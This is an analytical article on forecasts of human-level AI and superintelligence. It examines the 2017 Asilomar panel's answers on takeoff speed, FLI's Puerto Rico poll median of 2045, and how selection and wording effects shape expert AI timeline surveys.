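| Panelist | Is it possible? | Will it happen? | How soon after human-level AI? | What they wanted or feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | "No", as a joke | Joked; later said superintelligence or the end of civilization | Perhaps days, once AI equals the most inventive human | Good if brains get fast links to machines and access to AI is wide |
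| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | – | Safe technology, and a political system with good values |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes | Depends on the architecture | Shared safety procedures instead of a race |
| Sam Harris | Yes | Yes, unless a catastrophe or similar upheaval prevents it | – | More intelligence could cure diseases, but safety may take too long |
| Nick Bostrom | Yes | Probably | Hard to see how it could be slow | A slow transition |
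| David Chalmers | Yes | Yes | – | Feared a world run by AI without consciousness |
| Bart Selman | Yes | Yes | Uneven, with different abilities passing the human level at different times | – |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Accounts differ on when Musk made his joke. Metz writes that when the panel was asked whether superintelligence is possible, each person said "Yes" as the microphone passed along the line, and Musk said "No" when it reached him. The Marketing AI Institute reports that all nine agreed it is possible and that Musk joked at the next question. Both could be right if he made the same joke twice. Both treat his answer as a joke rather than his opinion, and Metz describes "knowing laughter" in the room.

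### Possible, probable and soon

Calling superintelligence possible means only that the laws of physics don't rule it out. The Marketing AI Institute traces the panel's confidence to three assumptions: that intelligence is an engineering problem, that processing power can grow without physical limit, and that a machine past a certain threshold could quickly improve itself.

Processing power has physical limits, but the possibility of superintelligence only requires that they lie well above what a brain achieves. Bostrom had told IEEE Spectrum that although the cortex runs on about 20 watts and still compares favourably with machines, the ultimate limits of computing hardware are far beyond those of biological tissue. Superintelligence would still be possible if it took a thousand years, so rapid self-improvement is not needed either.

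The question was still debated elsewhere, however. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) introduces a public conversation between Chalmers and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. More than 1,200 people filled a hall in Brooklyn to hear it.

To say that superintelligence will happen is to claim more, since people must also be able to build it, want to, and survive long enough. Here the answers look different from one another but may not be. Harris said yes, unless some catastrophe or world-changing event prevented it. Musk, once he was serious, said "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." Both men were giving a conditional forecast. The unconditional chance is smaller, and follows from a simple product:

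chance of superintelligence = chance of no catastrophe first × chance of superintelligence if there is none

Bostrom answered "probably", which made him sound like the most cautious person on the stage, but he may have included the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe, which the others mentioned separately or left out. Someone who gives such a catastrophe a 20% chance, and is 95% sure of superintelligence otherwise, would put the overall chance of superintelligence at 76% (0.8 × 0.95), which most people would call "probably". Sutton had made the same exception for self-destruction in 2015, and his estimate was 90%.

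The panelists agreed more on this question than AI researchers did elsewhere. A year earlier, at a New York University symposium that Hassabis and Selman also attended, the Future of Life Institute found "much less agreement about if or when" human-level AI would come. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, cautioned there that human-level AI might be quite far off because people know so little about how the human mind works.

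The Asilomar panelists did not vote on whether superintelligence would come soon. A panelist could answer "yes" to "Will it happen?" whether they expected it in 2030 or 2300. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, while Hassabis had put it many decades away. In 2018 Hassabis told Metz that he found Musk's views extreme, and also those of Mark Zuckerberg, who had called warnings like Musk's irresponsible. Hassabis wanted people to use the quiet years to prepare for when things would get serious "in the decades to come".

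Nature World News (2017) reports that Bostrom thought superintelligence might come in the next few decades. The article is careless and names the wrong institute as the video's publisher, but the estimate fits what Bostrom told IEEE Spectrum about human-level AI. Even if the report is accurate, it gives only one panelist's opinion.

### Days or years

The answers diverged when Tegmark asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Big Think gives the range as days to years. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* describes a consensus on years, with Musk as the exception, whereas the Marketing AI Institute reports that several people chose years and "others" chose days. Musk is the only person any of these sources quotes in favour of days, so 33rd Square's version is better supported. According to Nature World News, nobody said the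 transition would take more than 100 years. At least one summary of the panel misreports these durations as forecasts that superintelligence itself was only years away.

Musk said that if AI reached the level of "the smartest most inventive human", it could be only a matter of days before it was smarter than all of humanity put together. His starting point is far above ordinary human-level AI, and his end point is above the usual threshold for superintelligence because it compares AI with all humans combined. He also described this rapid advance only as a possibility. A person might accept his statement and still expect ten years to pass between a machine with average human abilities and one that equals the most inventive person alive.

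The case for a fast takeoff depends mainly on feedback. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines the speed of improvement as the effort put into making the machine smarter divided by the difficulty of improving it further. The effort grows slowly while people do all the work, but once the machine does most of it, the effort grows with the machine's intelligence, as in Good's argument. The speed of improvement then depends on whether the difficulty rises too.

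Suppose the first doubling of a machine's ability takes one year and superintelligence requires ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | Just under 2 years, the last doubling in about 17 hours |
| As long as the one before | 10 years |
| One and a half times as long as the one before | About 113 years |

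Three people who watched the first doubling together would agree on the facts and still forecast takeoffs of two, ten and 113 years. These figures are invented, and there is no accepted scale for measuring a doubling of intelligence. But they show why such a small group could disagree so widely, and why evidence from before the takeoff doesn't settle much. It would help to have evidence on whether research gets harder faster than researchers, human or artificial, get better at it.

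Bostrom told the panel that incentives were another reason to expect a fast transition. According to a rough transcription of parts of the discussion in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, he said that a slow transition would be great, but that the first to reach superintelligence gains such an advantage that nobody in a close race will want to wait. He thought a project could stop and think only if it had no rivals. He therefore favoured giving the leader enough of a lead to slow down "for a few months".

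Hassabis wanted the most capable developers to agree on safety procedures, and said that verifying their systems might take three years. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for up to six months without falling behind. To pause for a three-year check, it would need either a three-year lead or an agreement that every rival less than three years behind would pause too. Hassabis called this coordination problem a main challenge, and expected it to be hardest where national governments were involved.

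The arguments for a slower takeoff rest on processes that a machine cannot speed up by thinking. Hassabis said that the length of the takeoff would depend on the architecture that first delivers human-level AI. A program that improves by rewriting its own code is limited by its computers, but one that has to learn from experience must wait for the experience. George had made the same point in Puerto Rico. Even a very clever experimenter has to wait for a clinical trial to finish or a crop to grow.

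Selman objected to the idea of a single moment from which to start counting. "I think we'll go beyond human-level capabilities in a number of areas," he said, but not in all of them at once. Russell's narrow corridors of ability lead to the same view. If machines passed people at mathematics in 2025, at writing in 2030 and at handling unfamiliar objects in 2045, then human-level AI, defined as matching people at everything, would arrive in 2045, twenty years after machines became superhuman at mathematics. The step from there to superintelligence might look very short, but someone counting from 2025 would call the same history a slow takeoff because the whole change had taken decades.

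Kurzweil said that whenever a machine masters something, such as chess, Go or driving, people decide that it was not really AI. He expected a similar controversy over AGI, which would already have existed for a few years by the time the controversy settled. If he is right, nobody will be able to time the takeoff while it is happening, and a takeoff shorter than the controversy would end before people agreed that it had begun.

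AI researchers in general expected a slower transition than most of these panelists did. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes for an online discussion of Bostrom's book, summarizes surveys in which researchers gave superintelligence a 10% chance of coming within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years. If the probability rises in a straight line between those points, it reaches 50% after about 19 years. "Years" is too vague for an exact comparison, but it usually suggests less than two decades.

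Whether superintelligence follows human-level AI within days or years has little effect on its forecast date, since Kurzweil and Hassabis were decades apart on human-level AI itself. It matters far more to anyone who has to respond, because a government can pass a law in five years but not in five days. Tegmark told the panel that the timescale makes a huge difference, as 33rd Square reports, and Hassabis agreed that if things moved faster than society could react, it would be very hard to predict whether the result would be good.

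### What they wanted to happen

In its programme, FLI had also asked the panel "What would we like to happen?" The longer remarks show that most of the speakers would welcome superintelligence if certain conditions were met, though they differed on what those conditions were.

Musk wanted a direct connection between brain and machine. He regarded people with smartphones as cyborgs already, limited by how slowly they can get information out of their heads. He also wanted AI to be available to everyone, since a small group with such power could become dictators. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist in the audience, asked whether such wide access would be possible or whether those in front would keep pulling further ahead, as in other winner-take-all markets. If a lead grows by itself, a leader could slow down near the end of the takeoff, as Bostrom hoped, and still stay ahead, but it would be harder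 to make AI available to everyone.

Kurzweil doubted that technology alone could solve the problem. He said engineers might build the safest AI imaginable and then see a totalitarian government take it over. Harris thought people underrate how much they suffer from a lack of intelligence, since more of it might cure diseases such as cancer. Chalmers warned of a future dominated by AI in which there is no consciousness, according to Big Think's *Jaan Tallinn* page. No measure of ability would detect that absence, and such a world could contain superintelligence by every definition used at the conference.

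Bostrom expected a fast transition although he wanted a slow one, so his forecast was not wishful thinking. Musk and Tallinn had funded AI safety work, which would be more urgent if superintelligence were near or arrived suddenly. Their funding doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to examine their arguments and not just count their votes.

### Agreement by microphone

Nine people saying "yes" in a row make a strong impression, partly because one-word answers hide differences in confidence. If everyone says "yes" to whatever they consider more likely than not, someone who is 55% confident gives the same answer as someone who is 99% confident. If Tegmark had asked for percentages, the same nine opinions might have looked like a disagreement.

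Answering in turn can also make people's answers more alike. The ninth speaker has heard eight answers, and may treat them as evidence or may not want to be the first to disagree. A moderator can avoid this by having everyone write down an answer before anyone speaks. Musk's joke answer, "No", was funny only because the run of agreement had led everybody, including him, to expect "Yes".

The order of speaking probably mattered little for this panel, though. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk had all made their views public long before, and were unlikely to change them because of a neighbour's answer. The panelists also stopped agreeing as soon as Tegmark asked how long the takeoff would last.

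The choice of panelists seems more important. Four of the nine (Russell, Selman, Hassabis and Kurzweil) worked in AI research. The others were two philosophers, a writer and two entrepreneurs, all of whom had written about superintelligence or funded work on it. LeCun and Etzioni, who were much less impressed by the subject, sat on the morning panel about human-level AI. According to Metz, LeCun was among the Facebook researchers who tried over dinner in 2014 to talk Musk out of his fears. In 2018 Etzioni called the idea that people should start worrying about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. If those two had been on the superintelligence panel, the answers on whether it is possible might well have been the same, since something can be possible and still very unlikely, but the answers on whether it will happen might have been less uniformly "yes".

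### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Musk again described the two levels of AI that he had placed perhaps only days apart at Asilomar in 2017. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI was heading towards something "smarter than the smartest human" within the next few years, and then, as TIME reports, spoke of a level beyond that, smarter than all humans. This time he added a rough date for the lower level. In July 2025, by which time his company xAI was building such models, he found the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying", according to Hetzner (2025) in Fortune.

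In an interview with Thought Economics, Bostrom imagined what 50,000 more years of human science might achieve, including space colonies, cures for ageing and the uploading of minds into computers. He argued that superintelligence could deliver all this soon after its arrival because inventing would take much less time, though he granted that physical experiments would still be necessary. His point about experiments distinguishes how fast a machine becomes superintelligent from how fast the world then changes, which the 2017 panel tended to treat as one question. Even if a machine became superintelligent within days, the building and testing that followed could take decades.

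Two other Asilomar speakers have given more exact dates. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 discussion between Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei sat on the technical panel that followed the famous one in 2017. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AI with human-level abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei kept to his forecast that systems as good as Nobel laureates in several fields could appear in 2026 or 2027. He expected AI to get there through the feedback loop Good described, by writing code and doing research that improves the next AI.

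Hassabis agreed that AI was advancing rapidly in coding and mathematics, but thought the natural sciences would be harder. In 2017 he had said that the length of the takeoff would depend on the kind of machine. Nine years later he expected progress to vary by task, which was close to Selman's prediction of an uneven process. Amodei's loop depends most on coding, so AI could speed up AI research well before it matches people at laboratory work.

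## The polls of attendees

The talks and panels record only the views of people on stage, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also polled the AI researchers who attended the Puerto Rico conference. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an FLI web page for general readers, reports that their median answer for human-level AI was 2045 and that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

FLI lists this poll among surveys that asked how many years it would take for human-level AI to become at least 50% likely. If the researchers in Puerto Rico answered that question, 2045 was the median of the years in which they thought the chance would reach 50%.

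With a median of 2045, the researchers' average probability that human-level AI would arrive by that year could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. At least half of them put the chance at 50% or more, so the average would be at least 25% even if all the others put it at zero. At least half also named 2045 or a later year, which means they put the chance at 50% or less, so the average would be at most 75% even if everyone else was certain.

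### Missing details

FLI's page has no questionnaire, number of respondents, response rate or table of answers. It also doesn't explain how FLI counted anyone who answered "never".

The wording matters because "human-level" can mean several things, even to one person. In his book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark defines human-level AI as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, an interview about the book, he first gave a similar definition. He then said that the really interesting bar was a little lower, when machines are better than people at programming AI and at learning in general, because they could then become better at everything else. A researcher might expect machines to reach that lower bar in 2035 but to match humans at every cognitive task only in 2060. Without the questionnaire, nobody can tell which definition the researchers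 in Puerto Rico had in mind, or whether they all had the same one.

It is also unclear whether FLI asked for a probability. If it only asked "When?", some people may have named the most likely year, which is often earlier than the year when the cumulative chance reaches 50%. Someone who thinks 2035 is the likeliest year, but allows for long delays, might not reach 50% until 2050. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of forecasting surveys, notes the same problem with three surveys that asked for predictions but not probabilities.

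The number of respondents must have been small, since the 84 people on record for the conference included economists, lawyers and philosophers. The response rate also matters, because people who think a question has no sensible answer often skip it. Tom Mitchell, who spoke in the session on "how and when" without giving a year, might have left such a question blank. The timing of the poll could also have affected the results, since anyone who responded after Sutton's talk had just heard a leading expert give a 50% chance by 2040.

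Organizers of other small polls published more detail. AI Impacts lists a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute that had only 35 respondents, but its published details include the response rate, which was 41%. They also show that respondents had to assume no global catastrophe would halt progress and could answer "never". The Puerto Rico poll is not on the list, although the compilers were still adding surveys in 2016 or later.

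### What a median leaves out

Suppose five researchers answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2100 and 2500. Their median, the middle answer, is 2045, while their mean is 2142. Nobody named a year within four decades of that mean. Without the 2500 answer, it would be about 2052.

FLI therefore had good reason to report a median. If the last person had said 3000 instead of 2500, the median would still be 2045, while the mean would jump by a century. But very different groups can have the same median, as these invented answers show:

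| Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2035, 2045, 2100, 2500 | 2045 | 2142 |
| 2043, 2044, 2045, 2046, 2047 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 2020, 2025, 2045, never, never | 2045 | None |

The second group agrees almost to the year. In the third, two people expect human-level AI within ten years of the conference and two expect it never to come. FLI mentions guesses of hundreds of years, so the real group was not like the second one. But FLI doesn't mention the earliest answers, so the poll can't show whether any researchers expected human-level AI within a decade.

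The third group's median also depends on how the pollster treats the two answers of "never". It is 2045 if they count as later than any date, but 2025 if the pollster leaves them out. Tegmark writes in a later chapter that some leading experts guessed "never", though he doesn't connect this with the Puerto Rico poll.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by asking two questions, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone with these opinions would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% of 75%), so their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, not 2050.

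### 2045 or 2055

In the first chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark describes the same poll in almost the same sentence as FLI's page, but he gives the median as 2055 instead of 2045. He doesn't explain the difference, and FLI's page doesn't mention it. The page links to talks from Asilomar and recommends the book, so FLI was still editing it in 2017 or later, but the page still gives 2045.

The two years differ by one digit, so one of them may be a misprint. Tegmark may instead have recounted the answers differently, which could easily move the median by ten years in a small group. Suppose 40 researchers named a year, and the 20th, 21st and 22nd answers in date order were 2040, 2050 and 2060. The median would be halfway between the 20th and 21st answers, at 2045. If two more researchers had answered "never" and Tegmark later counted them as very late answers, the median would be halfway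 between the 21st and 22nd, at 2055. There is no evidence that this happened.

FLI also says that most AI researchers at Puerto Rico guessed a date before 2060. That is consistent with a median of either 2045 or 2055, but it makes a median far from the middle of the century unlikely. The best-supported figure is 2045, because FLI ran the poll and still publishes that year, but it isn't reliable to within a decade.

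### How FLI used the figure

FLI didn't present 2045 as a prediction. Its page lists two myths, that superhuman AI is certain to come this century and that it is certain not to. Against the first, FLI cites the fusion power plants and flying cars that never arrived, and the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. In that proposal, John McCarthy and three colleagues expected that ten people could make significant progress in one summer on machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Against the second, FLI cites Rutherford's "moonshine" and Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the first satellite.

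FLI cites the poll after these examples to show that present-day experts are no more certain. It concludes that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know". The choice of guests weakens this conclusion less than it would weaken a forecast. FLI had invited many people who took very powerful AI seriously, which probably made the median earlier than it would have been for AI researchers in general. Yet some guests expected to wait centuries, and a broader group would probably have disagreed at least as much.

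The roboticist Rodney Brooks held an opinion that would have widened the range. Tegmark writes that at a birthday party in December 2014, Brooks told him he was 100% sure that human-level AI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked by email whether he meant 99%, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%." The conference began a few weeks later. The caption to its group photo does not include Brooks or Andrew Ng, who was then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Tegmark calls each of them a "techno-skeptic".

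"We simply don't know" is a fair summary if it means that nobody can name the year with confidence, but it would be too strong to say that the researchers had no useful opinion. If they answered the question FLI describes, their average probability of human-level AI by the median year, whether 2045 or 2055, was at least 25%.

FLI's case for starting safety research, like Russell's, doesn't depend on a particular date for superintelligence. FLI compares a modest investment in this research to home insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably never burn down. By this argument, a median forecast of 2145 would have supported starting the research almost as well as 2045, provided that some experts still thought an earlier date possible.

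The date matters more when people have to decide how much to invest. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Ng cares about AI safety but gives priority to short-term problems because he expects advanced AI to take longer. Two people who both want safety research as insurance can disagree about how much to spend on it. If one thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI in 30 years and the other thinks there is a 2% chance, the first has 25 times as much reason to spend money on it now, other things being equal. FLI's argument supports some safety research on either view, but doesn't show how much.

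### From human-level to superhuman AI

On its page about superhuman AI, FLI asks how long it will take until machines greatly surpass human intelligence, but the poll it then cites was about human-level AI. The page has no poll result for the length of the takeoff from human-level to superhuman AI.

*What's superintelligent AI?*, an article on the book-summary site Shortform, begins by saying that Tegmark thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive until 2055. Further down, it correctly explains that 2055 was the survey result for AGI. The opening sentence misreports a poll of other people about human-level AI as Tegmark's own forecast of superintelligence.

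It would not be enough to take the median for human-level AI and add a median length for the takeoff from another survey. Suppose three researchers have these expectations:

| Researcher | Human-level AI | Length of takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 60 years | 2090 |
| B | 2045 | 2 years | 2047 |
| C | 2080 | 10 years | 2090 |
| Median | 2045 | 10 years | 2090 |

Adding the first two medians gives 2055, but the median date for superintelligence is 2090. The two differ because the person who expects human-level AI first also expects the slowest takeoff. To find the group's median for superintelligence, FLI would have had to ask each researcher for both dates, or just for the date of superintelligence.

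### Asilomar

At Asilomar, FLI surveyed all the attendees about how much they supported each version of the draft principles. Tegmark describes this survey, and an earlier round of comments by email, as a way to find out what a diverse group agreed on. Neither his account of the survey nor FLI's conference page gives results from any 2017 poll about AI timelines.

A second poll on dates would have been useful, since 48 people attended both conferences. Between the two, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, far earlier than Sutton had projected. FLI could have compared the same people's answers before and after the match, and learned whether they were predicting a particular year or always the same number of years ahead. Someone who always thinks human-level AI is 30 years away would answer 2045 in 2015 and 2047 in 2017, while someone following a fixed trend would answer 2045 both times. If AlphaGo's win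 had made attendees more optimistic, their second answer would have been earlier than their first.

Tegmark's later summary is too vague to show whether the median forecast was 2045 or 2055. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that in recent polls "maybe half or so" of AI researchers expected AGI within decades, while others, such as Brooks, expected it to take hundreds of years. He didn't name the polls, and "within decades" could mean 2040 or 2080.

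### The 2019 survey

FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a third conference, this one about AGI. The published programme, *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019), lists a talk on "polls about long-term goals" and a set of panels on the questions that had divided participants most in a survey. At Asilomar, FLI had instead used a survey to find statements that nearly everyone could accept.

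The programme lists five questions directly under that heading:

- Should we build superintelligence?
- What should happen to humans?
- Who or what should be in control?
- Would we prefer AGI to be conscious?
- What goal should civilization strive for?

None of them is about when anything will happen. Nearly all of the nine panelists at Asilomar had said that superintelligence would come, and in FLI's survey two years later, whether to build it was among the most divisive questions. A person can expect a technology and still oppose it, so these findings don't conflict.

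Gronlund gives no percentages for the survey, so the size of the disagreements is unknown. If participants were almost unanimous about everything else, a split of 80% to 20% could have been among the largest disagreements. The programme doesn't include the survey's wording or the number of people who answered. *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2019) and a short account by CSER (2019), one of the participating institutes, describe the conference's subjects but report no survey results.

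Tegmark preferred questions about goals. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people shouldn't spend so much time asking what will happen, as though they were passive bystanders, because they are the ones creating the future. This is a fair objection to treating 2045 as a fixed date, but a forecast can still help people choose what to do, since their options depend on how much time they have.

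The 2019 organizers kept some forecasting. On the second day of the workshop before the conference, four people discussed which ingredients of a future scenario were most likely and why, and participants then worked on scenarios in small groups. On the last morning of the main conference, everyone voted electronically on which actions to take first. FLI released no videos of the workshop, and its programme page has no dates for AGI from any of these sessions.

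The year 2045 came up again that spring. Kumar announced that FLI was helping to organize a summit in March 2019 at which experts would imagine a plausible and desirable "AI-filled world of 2045". The organizers had chosen the year as the setting for a story, and the announcement doesn't mention the 2015 poll.

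## How the polls compare with surveys of AI researchers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has not published the questionnaire behind its Puerto Rico median of 2045, but other researchers have published theirs. Their surveys from 2006 to 2018 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to the second half of the century. Much of that range depends on whom they asked and how they worded the question.

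### Conference guests and invited experts

The closest parallel to FLI's poll is a paper form that guests filled in at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the results from 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Sandberg and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked by which year it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2050, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080.

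Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt", partly because the guests had selected themselves. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014) argues that the guests probably gave earlier dates than equally expert people who did not attend, because a conference on how AI will affect the world attracts researchers who expect it to do so soon. Only eight of the 35 guests worked in AI or robotics. On the same form, the median guest gave IBM's Watson computer a 64.5% chance of beating the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month, and Watson won.

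Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a survey to 549 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They chose an easier milestone, a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point. This second question is about superintelligence, which FLI's poll did not cover.

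| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% |
| Guests at two conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% |
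| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% |

The combined median of 2040 matches the AGI guests' median and is earlier than every other group's. The AGI guests gave 72 of the 170 answers, so they had the most influence on the combined median. They had attended meetings that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted, which probably made them more willing to reply. The plain average of the four medians is 2047.

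The groups differed much more about superintelligence. Attendees of the AGI conference gave it a 90% chance within 30 years, while the most-cited authors gave it 50%. The attendees' answers considerably raised the combined figure of 75%, which readers of Bostrom's book discussed as the view of AI researchers.

A conference's outlook doesn't always shift its guests' forecasts much, though. Many guests at the philosophy conference were critical of claims of easy progress in AI, and their median was still 2048. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of the medians, but only seven people gave that answer for the 50% mark, too few to change the median much. For the 90% mark, 28 people did, a sixth of the total, and counting them as later than any date would probably push that median past the published 2075.

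Attendees were much more sceptical at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College whose participants included many prominent AI researchers and all the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop. According to Müller and Bostrom, 123 people voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never", so 81% did not expect this before 2056. Simulating "every other aspect" of intelligence is a high bar, and opinion may have changed in the nine years before Puerto Rico. Still, the Dartmouth result was very different from the one Sandberg and Bostrom got when they surveyed a conference in 2011.

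### Writing to everyone who published

A survey can choose its respondents without relying on a conference's guest list. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote in May and June 2016 to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues for machine learning. They received 352 responses, a rate of 21%. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would have no special reason to open the survey.

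Grace and colleagues defined their milestone as the point at which unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The average respondent gave a 10% chance of reaching it within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of people who had ignored the invitation, and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. This rules out a large bias from those traits, but not from opinions that don't appear in public profiles.

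Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected the milestone in 30 years, and those from North America in 74 years. Neither seniority nor citations made a comparable difference. Most guests at Asilomar were American or European, and 48 of them had also been in Puerto Rico. If the AI researchers in Puerto Rico came from the same places, an ordinary sample of researchers from there would have given a median later than 2061, because it would have lacked the respondents educated in Asia, who gave the earliest dates. The Puerto Rico median was instead 16 years earlier than 2061.

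Toby Walsh, who sat on the takeoff panel at the Asilomar workshop, found similar dates in his own survey. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that the median date for a 50% chance was 2065 among 200 AI authors, 2061 among 101 robotics specialists, and 2039 among 548 people who had read an online article about a poker-playing program. FLI's 2045 is closer to the readers' median than to either expert group's.

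### One questionnaire at three conferences

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors ran the clearest test of how much the choice of conference affects the results. In the summer of 2018 they approached attendees at random at ICML and IJCAI, two large general conferences in Stockholm, and at HLAI, a joint meeting in Prague on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers (40%). Everyone answered essentially the same questions within a few months, so changes in wording or in the field's opinion over time can't explain differences between the groups.

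The questions defined several levels of automation, each as a share of the tasks people are paid to do. The median respondent expected a single system to be able to do 90% of these tasks in 32.5 years and 99% in 50 years. In a regression that controlled for type of job, region and gender, HLAI attendees gave earlier dates for every level, and the difference was strong at 90% and above.

For the 99% system, attending HLAI changed the logarithm of the expected waiting time by −0.774. If this is the natural logarithm, the waiting time is multiplied by

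e^−0.774 ≈ 0.46

so where someone at ICML expected to wait 60 years, a comparable person at HLAI expected to wait about 28. HLAI attendees also left a shorter interval between their 10% and 90% dates. They were both earlier and more certain, so the confidence of a group's answers is no sign that the group is typical.

This is a selection effect, meaning that the people who answer differ from the group a reader takes them to represent. Researchers who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to go to a conference about it, or people who spend time at such conferences may come to expect it sooner. The survey can't separate these two causes, but in either case the published average is a misleading guide to the whole field.

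Applying a factor as large as HLAI's to Puerto Rico's forecast would lengthen the wait from 30 years to 65 for the field at large, moving the date from 2045 to 2080. This is only an illustration, because FLI's guest list was more mixed than HLAI's. But Müller and Bostrom's groups and the 2018 survey both suggest that guests who already take very powerful AI seriously give earlier dates.

### Every task or every job

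Grace and colleagues found an even larger difference among the same kind of people by changing the question. In 2016 they also asked a subset of respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, or come very close. Yet the average forecast reached a 50% probability after 45 years for all tasks and after 122 years for all jobs.

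If the two questions describe the same event, the extra 77 years are a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023, and the gap was over 60 years each time. They don't know the reason, but they point out two other differences between the questions:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
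- Before the question about jobs, people gave dates for four occupations and named one that they thought would be among the last to go.

Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate may well answer more cautiously. Respondents may also have been thinking of how slowly employers replace workers, although both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

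A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents in 2023 gave the years in which the chance that machines could do every task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so a perfectly consistent person would give matching answers to both versions. The first half's answers reached a 50% chance in 17 years, or 2040, and the second half's in 34 years, or 2057. Grace and colleagues combined the two because nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts. The 17-year gap between the two halves is larger than the ten-year gap between the two medians for Puerto Rico, FLI's 2045 and Tegmark's 2055.

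### Whether 2045 matched expert opinion

| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 conference guests | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| FLI, 2015 | AI researchers in Puerto Rico | "Human-level AI" | 2045 |
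| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 published authors | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 attendees of three conferences | 99% of paid tasks, by one system | 2068 |

In January 2015, 2045 was in line with recent surveys, halfway between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and Sandberg and Bostrom's 2050. Later surveys, which reached far more people with no known interest in the subject, contradicted it. These surveys suggest that 2045 was a typical answer for people who went to meetings about advanced AI but early for AI researchers as a whole.

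Some of the 16-year gap between Puerto Rico and the 2016 survey may come from a difference in the questions. Grace and colleagues note that their milestone is harder than earlier ones, which by itself should make the date later. Müller and Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited authors, who were not conference guests, and the 29 who answered still gave 2050. That is a small sample, though, and they were forecasting the easier milestone.

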